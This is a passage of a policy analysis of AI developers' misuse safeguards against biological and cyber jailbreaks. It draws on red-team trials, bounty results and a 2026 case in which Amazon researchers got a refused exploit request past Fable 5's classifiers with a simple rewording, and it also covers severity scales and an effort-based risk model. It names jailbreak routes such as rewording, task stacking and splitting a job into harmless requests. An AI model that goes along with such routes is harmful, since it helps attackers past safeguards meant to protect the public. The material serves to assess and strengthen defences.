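Differences between the two cases partly justify this. People who run vulnerable software often have to install the patch themselves, so they need to know about the flaw, whereas a developer can change the classifiers on its own servers without its users doing anything. A patch also usually removes the flaw, while retraining a classifier only makes an attack less likely to work.

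These differences are reasons to keep the prompts secret, but not dates and counts. For each universal jailbreak, a developer could publish when it received the report, when it released a fix, whether the finder confirmed that the fix worked, and how broad and accurate the jailbreak was. None of this would help anyone repeat the attack. Anthropic has proposed a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, partly so that developers and governments can discuss them in the same terms. A similar scale for biology would give the published records a common format. Outsiders could then calculate *R* and *D* for the reported jailbreaks and compare them with the forecast.

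## Is the bar aimed at the right attacks?

Some critics think universal jailbreaks are the wrong target, because an attacker could do serious harm without one. Others accept the target but doubt the evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. More testing could settle the second dispute but not the first, because even a perfect search for universal jailbreaks reveals nothing about attackers who don't need them. Publishing the date of every report and repair would have the same limitation.

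### When a few answers are enough

The bar is based on the assumption that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a model could instead write a workable plan in one sitting, a narrow jailbreak would give the attacker most of the help the model can provide. A developer could then pass every test for universal jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to the main route of attack.

Anthropic concedes part of this, writing in its February 2026 risk report that it would be less confident in its safeguards if short interactions gave significant help. But it replies that someone with months to spend would probably gain far more from continued help than from a single session, and that its safeguards are meant to block brief requests as well as long projects.

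One of Anthropic's trials supports both sides. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. An increase of about 2.5 times is a lot of help from a short period of access, though it fell below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for ASL-3. But all the participants made critical errors, so someone who tried to carry out such a plan would presumably get stuck and have to go back to the model, as the bar assumes.

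The specialists who tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI in July 2025 reached a similar view. Seven of them spent three to five hours each with an unguarded version. They thought its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months, and that the real danger was a persistent, resourceful novice.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't pick up from written instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If written instructions are often enough, attackers may need less troubleshooting than developers think. But one person's success doesn't show how many others would fail, and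 making an explosive is a different task from growing a virus. Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

The evidence favours the developers for the models of 2025. But their reply depends on the models making mistakes that send an attacker back for more help, so it could stop being true. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, because it reserves such expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3. That makes sense for choosing a safeguard level, but it means Anthropic isn't using these trials to check whether its strongest models still make those mistakes.

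### Fifty hours in a project of months

Commenters on Anthropic's 2026 policy argued that jailbreaking is at most a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building a weapon. If the project takes three months of full-time work, or about 520 hours, finding a universal jailbreak adds about 2% if it takes 10 hours and about 10% if it takes 50. One commenter estimated that finding one takes roughly 10 hours for almost any model.

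Others in the discussion replied that Anthropic's biology safeguards take longer to beat. A tester estimated that one general method, which Anthropic has since blocked, took about 40 person-hours. The objection still largely stands, because 40 hours is only 8% of the project's time.

A better reply is that finding a universal jailbreak takes skill as well as time. Most people who entered Anthropic's public challenge never finished it, however long they spent, and a would-be attacker who needs a model's help with biology is unlikely to be an expert jailbreaker too. The search also involves many failed attempts, any of which might get the attacker banned.

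People disagree about how much bans help. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 review on the blog AI Lab Watch, banned users can probably just use several accounts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is also doubtful about relying on usage monitoring, "given the state of jailbreaking".

The objection therefore holds for attackers who can jailbreak a model themselves or recruit someone who can, as one commenter who defended Anthropic's classifiers conceded. It is much weaker for people who depend on public jailbreaks, whom Anthropic worries about most.

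### Harm without a jailbreak

An attacker might get useful help without ever asking a forbidden question. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a model with good safeguards can still significantly improve an attacker's chances by helping with tasks that each look innocent. A test for universal jailbreaks would not count this as a failure, because none of the answers would break a rule.

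Anthropic thinks this route is unlikely to work because it designed its safeguards to limit such tactics. OpenAI lists it among the remaining risks of ChatGPT Agent, describing users who combine individually harmless information across sessions. OpenAI calls the risk low and cites a trial with novices as evidence.

OpenAI ran the trial in two waves. In the first, experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety checked that the method worked. The second used contractors trained in science or technology subjects other than biology. They spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT Agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. One quiz was about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other was about anthrax. Participants could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and had ChatGPT Agent for the other. Graders gave partial credit for specific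 and complete answers.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT Agent | Average score with ChatGPT Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI designed the trial to detect an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations, which it calls a large effect, though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It then tested whether the improvement was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Testing in the opposite direction would give about 0.05 and 0.01, so the trial is fairly good evidence that the true effect was smaller than 0.6.

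It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Combining the margins of error for the abrin quiz gives a range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, which would raise the average score by a third. For anthrax, the range is from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 11.

A bigger problem is that the trial didn't test the threat OpenAI cites it against. That threat is someone who patiently collects harmless-looking answers over many sessions, but each quiz lasted an hour. OpenAI chose the right kind of evidence, since measuring what people achieve can reveal help that no filter would flag. It would learn more by giving novices several weeks and rewarding them for making progress without triggering a block. Until someone runs such a trial, the objection has no good answer, and it is the one a search for universal jailbreaks is least able to address.

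### Agents that do more in one session

The developers base their argument on the number of questions an attacker asks, but an agent can turn one request into a long series of steps. Two virologists from SecureBio, with six and ten years of laboratory experience, spent about ten hours testing ChatGPT Agent. They found that they could "stack" tasks more effectively than with earlier models, getting background, experimental design, protocols and practical advice in a single interaction. If one session can replace dozens of questions, an attacker needs a jailbreak to work for only an afternoon, and a fix five days later would be too late.

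Packing the work into one session doesn't necessarily reduce the number of checks a jailbreak has to get past. OpenAI ran its monitors on the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. An agent that only produces text also can't speed up a culture that takes days to grow, and the attacker has to come back to it when an experiment fails.

Agents could still reduce the number of setbacks. If public jailbreaks worked for five days in every 25, ten setbacks would add about 80 days of waiting to an attacker's project. If an agent's better planning cut the setbacks to three, the wait would fall to about 24 days. In 2025 OpenAI's specialists found the agent weaker on tasks that required it to use tools, partly because of technical glitches, but this finding offers little reassurance about the much stronger models released since.

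The objection is already persuasive for cyberattacks, where the agent can do much of the work itself. For biology, its strength depends on how much of the troubleshooting still has to be done in the laboratory.

### Chemistry, experts and states

Developers have built most of this evidence around biology. Anthropic prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It argues that an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a comparable catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to notice. OpenAI uses biological tests as an indicator for both biology and chemistry because it considers the potential harm from biology more severe.

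This is a reasonable way to rank catastrophes, but a single chemical attack could kill many people without approaching the scale of a pandemic. A developer that reports strong biology safeguards has shown little about how well it guards against chemical attacks.

The focus on novices is harder to defend, because narrow jailbreaks are more useful to people with training than to novices. OpenAI's specialists thought ChatGPT Agent would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience.

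In February 2026, Anthropic's main argument about experts was that its models weren't good enough to help them build novel weapons. Specialists who tested Claude Opus 4.6 found that it helped them do research faster and more broadly but didn't consistently produce new ideas. In a separate trial, people with doctorates tried to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their work contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic treats 1.8 or more as ruling out the higher level of danger. In June, this argument stopped being sufficient because Claude Mythos 5 was much more capable.

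Evidence of real misuse also suggests that the attackers are experts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report includes cases of biological misuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models.

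Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common state-backed attackers are compared with novices. The biological cases also didn't involve Fable or Mythos models. But the cases show that developers can't put off defending against trained, well-funded attackers. The number of hours a jailbreak takes matters less against these attackers because they can pay for the hours.

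### Models anyone can download

The bar means little for a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that such models presumably can't meet Anthropic's recommended standard.

American policy has so far left this gap open. According to Forkast, a trade publication, the White House AI framework of August 2026 excludes such models from federal security review. Forkast contrasts Anthropic's restrictions with Evo 2, a genomics model that anyone can download.

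Downloadable models are a reason not to rely on the bar alone. Safeguards on a hosted model still keep attackers from using capabilities that downloadable models lack. Once a downloadable model can do the same things, making the hosted one harder to jailbreak achieves little, and protection has to come from elsewhere, such as better defences against disease. How long the safeguards remain useful therefore depends partly on when companies that never agreed to the bar release comparable models.

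### What outside reviewers concluded

Reviewers have mostly rated the choice of target more favorably than the evidence that the safeguards work. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* is Teran's 2025 review of OpenAI's safeguards for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Teran accepts that an attacker would need weeks or months of help and praises OpenAI for building its safeguards around that finding. But Teran leaves several questions open, including how well the safeguards resist jailbreaking and how quickly OpenAI can detect and stop an attacker. "Industry Leading" in the title therefore refers to the approach, and Teran thinks the real test will be how the protections work in practice.

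AI Lab Watch reviewed the same release and was more sceptical. Its *ChatGPT Agent* judges that OpenAI had shown its safeguards to be "moderately robust" and had made about as good a case as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and a better one than any other company. It says the shakiest part of OpenAI's argument is the assumption that users won't be able to jailbreak the system persistently. It also points out a weakness in how developers report their tests. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that red teamers found, so the published results no longer show how hard it would be to find the next one.

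The reviewer also worries less about this kind of misuse than about misaligned models or stolen weights, and expects misuse through a company's own service to be relatively easy to solve. On that view, the bar may be a sensible response to one of the smaller risks.

Two groups that grade whole companies gave them low marks in summer 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%. These grades combine many subjects, so they don't show whether either group thought universal jailbreaks were the right target, or even whether the biology safeguards worked.

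The most detailed outside review of an Anthropic risk report, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), covers the February report's section on AI systems that automate research. METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its argument there, and expected the company to revise the public version in response. This shows that outside review can change a company's argument, but it isn't evidence for or against the biology section.

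### Average answer rates

Instead of searching for universal jailbreaks, developers can measure an average failure rate, like the one in xAI's policy. OpenAI also measured such rates for ChatGPT Agent. On difficult prompts written by red teamers with relevant doctorates, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for an older model, o4-mini. On a filtered sample resembling real traffic, the figures were 96.9% and 90.5%.

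Averages like these are easy to produce, so a developer can recalculate them for every version to spot when an update has made a model worse. They also count narrow failures, which a search for universal jailbreaks leaves out.

But an average failure rate can hide a universal jailbreak, even when there are two layers of defense. The model responded unsafely to 12.1% of the difficult prompts, and OpenAI's monitor missed 16.2% of a different set of difficult examples. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of dangerous answers would get through both, and someone who asked 40 questions would get about one useful answer. If one jailbreak got past both layers every time, that person would get all 40. Yet that jailbreak would barely change the average if it appeared in only a few of the test prompts.

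An average rate therefore works better as an addition to the bar than as a replacement for it.

### Turning effort into risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a more ambitious alternative. The authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Instead of asking whether a universal jailbreak exists, they measure how much work it takes to get each answer and then estimate how many attackers that work would put off. Their method goes like this:

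1. Specialists write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. Red teamers try to get answers by any means, and the developer records how many each person has after each hour.
3. A separate test estimates how much time a ban costs, and the developer adds that to the hours.
4. A mathematical model converts the total into an estimate of expected harm.

The second step deals with an objection that the usual bar can't. Red teamers may submit anything they like, so a series of innocent-looking questions that produces the information counts in the same way as a universal jailbreak, and both are judged by how long it took to get the information.

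The central equation in the fourth step is simple. Let *u*(*t*) be an attacker's chance of success after *t* hours with an unguarded model, and *g*(*t*) the chance with a guarded one. If the attacker asks *Q* questions an hour and spends *E*(*r*) hours in total getting past the safeguards for *r* answers, then

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success *E*(*r*) hours later. Some attackers will have given up by then. The developer averages the chance of success over how long attackers are willing to persist, then multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage from a successful one. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to get the harm that the model adds.

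The numbers in this example are invented. A project takes 1,000 hours without AI and 400 hours with an unguarded model. Attackers are willing to spend 200 hours on average, and the share who will spend at least *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/200). A universal jailbreak takes either 10 or 50 hours to find and then works on every question with no further effort. In the last two rows, the attacker also gets banned once for every five hours of searching and loses 20 hours each time.

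| Situation | Total hours | Attackers in 1,000 who persist to the end | Number added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 7 | 0 |
| Unguarded model | 400 | 135 | 129 |
| 10-hour jailbreak, no bans | 410 | 129 | 122 |
| 50-hour jailbreak, no bans | 450 | 105 | 99 |
| 10-hour jailbreak, with bans | 450 | 105 | 99 |
| 50-hour jailbreak, with bans | 650 | 39 | 32 |

Here, without bans, the safeguards remove about 5% of the added risk if a universal jailbreak takes 10 hours and 23% if it takes 50. With bans, they remove 23% and 75%. A pass-or-fail test would treat the two jailbreaks alike because both are universal. Jailbreaking would have to take 600 hours in total to remove all the added risk, because the model saves that much time.

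The example partly supports the commenters who thought tens of hours were too little. Fifty hours of work is a modest obstacle, and becomes a serious one only if bans set attackers back substantially. It is weaker still against determined attackers. If attackers were willing to spend 2,000 hours on average, a safeguard that took 50 hours to jailbreak and wasn't backed by bans would remove less than 10% of the added risk.

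These figures apply to attackers who find the jailbreak themselves. Once someone publishes it, other attackers can find it with almost no effort, and the risk rises back towards the level without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict the model within one month would therefore act in time. If attackers could cause the harm within days, a one-month response would be far too slow.

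Anthropic could object that nobody knows the number of attempts or the chance of success, as it did in 2025 when it declined to set a numerical target. Clymer and colleagues admit that their model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers. A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing only its measurements of how many hours testers needed to get each number of answers, and letting readers supply their own assumptions about attackers.

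The method shares a weakness with the bar it would replace. Clymer and colleagues designed it for novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. They say the method is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm.

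## What happened when a government acted on a jailbreak called narrow?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. By the standard developers use, a narrow jailbreak doesn't justify withdrawing a model, but the order led Anthropic to switch Fable off for everyone for nearly three weeks. The dispute was about hacking, but some of its lessons also apply to biology.

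### From release to return

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. It gives Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have got past Fable's cyber safeguards. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users. |
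| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier. |

The order was a letter to a single company, Anthropic, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to the models. Americans could legally have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

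Export controls are an odd remedy for a jailbreak because they limit who can use a model without strengthening its safeguards. Even if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using the same jailbreak. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick, describes the order as an apparently "significant new application" of these powers.

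### What Anthropic had tested

Before the release, Anthropic had asked testers to look for both universal cyber jailbreaks and task-specific ones, which get the model to complete only one task, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not expect them to be unbreakable. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would be due to the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability.

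| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, on Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, on Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
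| Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, and about five more looking for a universal one | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, mostly on the same stand-in | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), on Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then partial success on longer tasks |

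These results are strong, but bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. And most of their attempts were on the stand-in model, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable's.

AISI's result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Its testers quickly got answers to questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. That might well count as universal under AISI's usual definition, which is an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Anthropic could reply that a universal cyber jailbreak has to work on complete tasks, which AISI had not yet managed reliably. That requirement is reasonable because cyberattacks usually take many steps, but it makes "no universal jailbreak" a narrower claim than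 it sounds.

AISI warned that its findings were interim and that its times shouldn't be compared with those for other models. It was still improving the attack when Anthropic released Fable.

Within days of the launch, a hacker also claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt, but Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The government acted on the report from Amazon, not on this claim.

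### What Amazon found, and Anthropic's defence

Amazon's researchers found that Fable refused a request about insecure code but accepted a simple rewording of it. The model then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, the company made three main arguments:

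1. Testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.
2. The reported jailbreak was narrow, and other public models could find the same flaws without one.
3. If regulators recalled models for narrow jailbreaks, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The first argument doesn't address the government's concern. If officials thought a narrow jailbreak could be dangerous, a failed search for universal ones wouldn't reassure them.

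The second argument is stronger, and Anthropic later gave more evidence for it, finding that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. An attacker would therefore have gained little or nothing from using Fable to get these results.

That evidence covers only the results in Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the researchers had given Fable code with known vulnerabilities. A test on known flaws can't show whether the technique would let Fable find new ones that weaker models miss. To find out, Anthropic could have applied the technique to unfamiliar code and compared what Fable and the weaker models found.

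The third argument depends on which rule the government applied. If any narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, almost no model could stay on the market. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, published that same June, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard such prompts are to find, but it does mean that no model could meet a release condition of perfect resistance. The government, however, described a different rule from one that would recall a model over any narrow jailbreak.

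### The government's case

White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites a Politico report that officials considered the order a last resort.

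In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official says Fable was singled out because other models fall below the level of ability that Mythos reached and so are not national security threats. The official says any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. A source familiar with the government's thinking blames Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and for dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

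Together, these statements suggest a rule that the developer of an exceptionally capable model must fix a reported jailbreak or pause access. Such a rule wouldn't halt every release, so Anthropic's third argument is too broad. But the government still needed some evidence that this jailbreak was serious. Officials were worried about abilities that only Mythos had, and by Anthropic's account the jailbreak didn't unlock any of them.

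The government may have had other evidence. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Lutnick as citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", which are a broader concern than whether one prompt works. In export control, the term generally means the risk of a product reaching people who shouldn't have it.

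The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. A source close to the company added that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

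The episode is harder to interpret because Anthropic was already in court over the government's decision to label it a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors. Sacks denied that the two were connected.

### What security researchers thought

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. In her view, the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending software need every day, and getting it was "not a guardrail bypass". She also thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders.

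About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that models of this class were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that defenders were already using other models for the same work.

The opposing case came mostly from companies and officials. Amazon called officials even though it is a major investor in Anthropic and had a financial reason to keep quiet. At least five other companies also called. The calls show that several companies were concerned, but not that the jailbreak was dangerous. Kahn notes that attackers could use the same process to find vulnerabilities, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

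*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the jailbreak's severity as "contested" and does not take a side. It attributes the crisis to the lack of any established process for judging severity. It also lists cutting off public access as one possible response to a sufficiently dangerous jailbreak.

The researchers' objection seems right about the publicly described findings. It is weaker as a general defence of Fable's safeguards, because a model that refuses a request and then accepts a simple rewording applies its rule inconsistently. Whether this inconsistency matters depends on the rule's purpose.

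### The safety margin

Anthropic made the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and truly harmful requests score at least 80. If the classifier blocks scores of 75 and above, a disguise that lowers the score by 10 points will get some harmful requests through. If it blocks scores of 50 and above, the same disguise unblocks only requests that would have scored between 50 and 59. Harmful requests would still score at least 70, so the model won't answer them even though the disguise gets other requests past the classifier.

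Anthropic uses this idea to sort jailbreaks into three grades:

- **Minor:** the jailbreak unblocks requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but none of the clearly harmful ones.
- **Narrow harmful:** it unblocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers most of these to be of low to moderate severity.
- **Universal:** it unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

Blocking more harmless requests as a safety margin makes serious jailbreaks harder. It also makes minor jailbreaks more common, because people have more chances to get a harmless request through and announce that they have jailbroken the model. Officials and journalists then need some way to tell that the jailbreak is minor.

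Anthropic graded every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June as minor, including Amazon's. This grade fits the vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit. In the more detailed list of categories Anthropic published after Fable's return, fixing simple or known vulnerabilities is "benign", and finding flaws that other models can find is "low-risk dual use". But exploit development is "high-risk dual use", which Fable is supposed to block. The exploit could therefore count as a narrow harmful jailbreak, even though much weaker models could write the same code.

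### The new classifier

Fable returned with a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Fable also now refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. So Moussouris was wrong that a developer couldn't block this technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.

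The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable would handle a different rewording. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* rightly attributes this judgement to Anthropic's account. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic didn't claim.

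CAISI's view, if Anthropic has described it accurately, is awkward for the government. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, and its praise covers both the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed and their replacement.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and to have a team watch for reports around the clock. These promises address the complaint that Anthropic had been slow to act, but they don't settle how serious a jailbreak must be before a company has to withdraw a model.

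### A scale with four axes

Anthropic's proposed answer is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it drafted with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four axes to get an initial level.

The last column below applies the axes to Amazon's finding. It is an interpretation of the public evidence, not an official score.

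| Axis | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have | Zero, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | More than one vulnerability, but no wide range of attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Probably fairly high for the prompt, though the researchers did some of the work by hand |
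| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | High once the press had described it |

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Amazon's finding would therefore be informational on Anthropic's evidence, however easy it was to use. This is sensible if the evidence is right, but it makes the result depend heavily on who measures the gain. Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, and its own defence was strongest on capability gain, the axis that can end the scoring.

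Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the risk, but they can't lower it. This prevents a company from calculating a high level and then arguing it down, though the company could still choose low scores to begin with.

Breadth is only one of the four axes, so a narrow jailbreak can rank high. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth. But Anthropic says that a new, critical vulnerability in software that much of the world uses could alone justify a higher level, even if the technique is unreliable. Other reasons to raise the level include the lack of a quick fix and the ability to combine the jailbreak with another one.

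Conversely, a universal jailbreak of a weak model could score zero because it gives an attacker nothing new. The scale therefore measures something different from the bar for biology, where developers treat breadth as the main sign of danger.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two versions, someone jailbreaks a model that month and it finds the flaw when no other tool can, which makes the jailbreak severe. In a third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but the score is zero because attackers can now find it with any scanner.

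Comparing a jailbreak with the tools already available is the right way to estimate what it adds, but it means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity of another company's jailbreaks. If a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can easily jailbreak, a jailbreak of Fable adds less to what attackers can do, so its severity score falls even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous.

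### Reception and later use

Resilient Cyber, a cybersecurity newsletter, responded to the first outline of the scale and called the four axes a "solid foundation". Its main worry comes from CVSS, the scoring system security teams have long used for software flaws. CVSS scores describe how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or an organisation is exposed to it. Research cited in the article found that fixing flaws in order of severity alone worked about as well as choosing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

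A jailbreak score could mislead people in the same way. A jailbreak matters much more on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot, but none of the four axes covers what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber also argues that an independent body should run the scale, since AI companies would otherwise be grading flaws in their own products. It suggests OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author helped found that project and acknowledges the bias.

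A few days before Anthropic published its outline, CNAS had proposed four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the unblocked material is) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth is the most useful addition because it distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that works throughout a long task. AISI's early success on Fable differed from its later partial results in depth. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. Those agencies, rather than the developer, would then make the decisive measurement, which is capability gain.

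By September, Anthropic was using its severity scale to report its own results. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that offers attackers a large gain. Finding no critical jailbreak is a weaker assurance than finding no universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might not qualify as critical.

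Anthropic had also changed its rules about what to block. It released Opus 5 in July with Fable's safeguards but let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, and it extended this to Fable 5.1. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. Within three months of the order, anyone could openly ask for much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. This supports Anthropic's view that the original finding was mostly harmless. It also shows that a count of jailbreaks can fall because the developer changed the rules, even if the safeguards work no better.

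The outside tests of Fable 5.1 produced a case that is harder to rate on the scale. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got a working exploit by combining Fable's answers to permitted requests with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided, in which case the capability gain would be zero. If that is wrong, attackers can gain something from Fable using only answers its rules allow, which is the problem critics raised about biology.

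### What carries over to biology

Fable's biology safeguards also have a safety margin, and at first they blocked almost the whole subject. Anthropic announced a narrower margin in an August post, but the post doesn't extend the severity scale to biology. If a biologist had tricked Fable into answering a textbook question in June, the jailbreak would have been minor, and officials would have had the same problem of deciding whether it mattered.

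Anthropic's best argument about the Amazon report was that weaker models produced the same cybersecurity results. That argument may not work for a biology jailbreak, because Anthropic's own assessments found that Fable could give a malicious user biology abilities "they could not find anywhere else". A narrow jailbreak that unblocked one of those abilities would score above zero for capability gain, and its narrowness would be much less reassuring.

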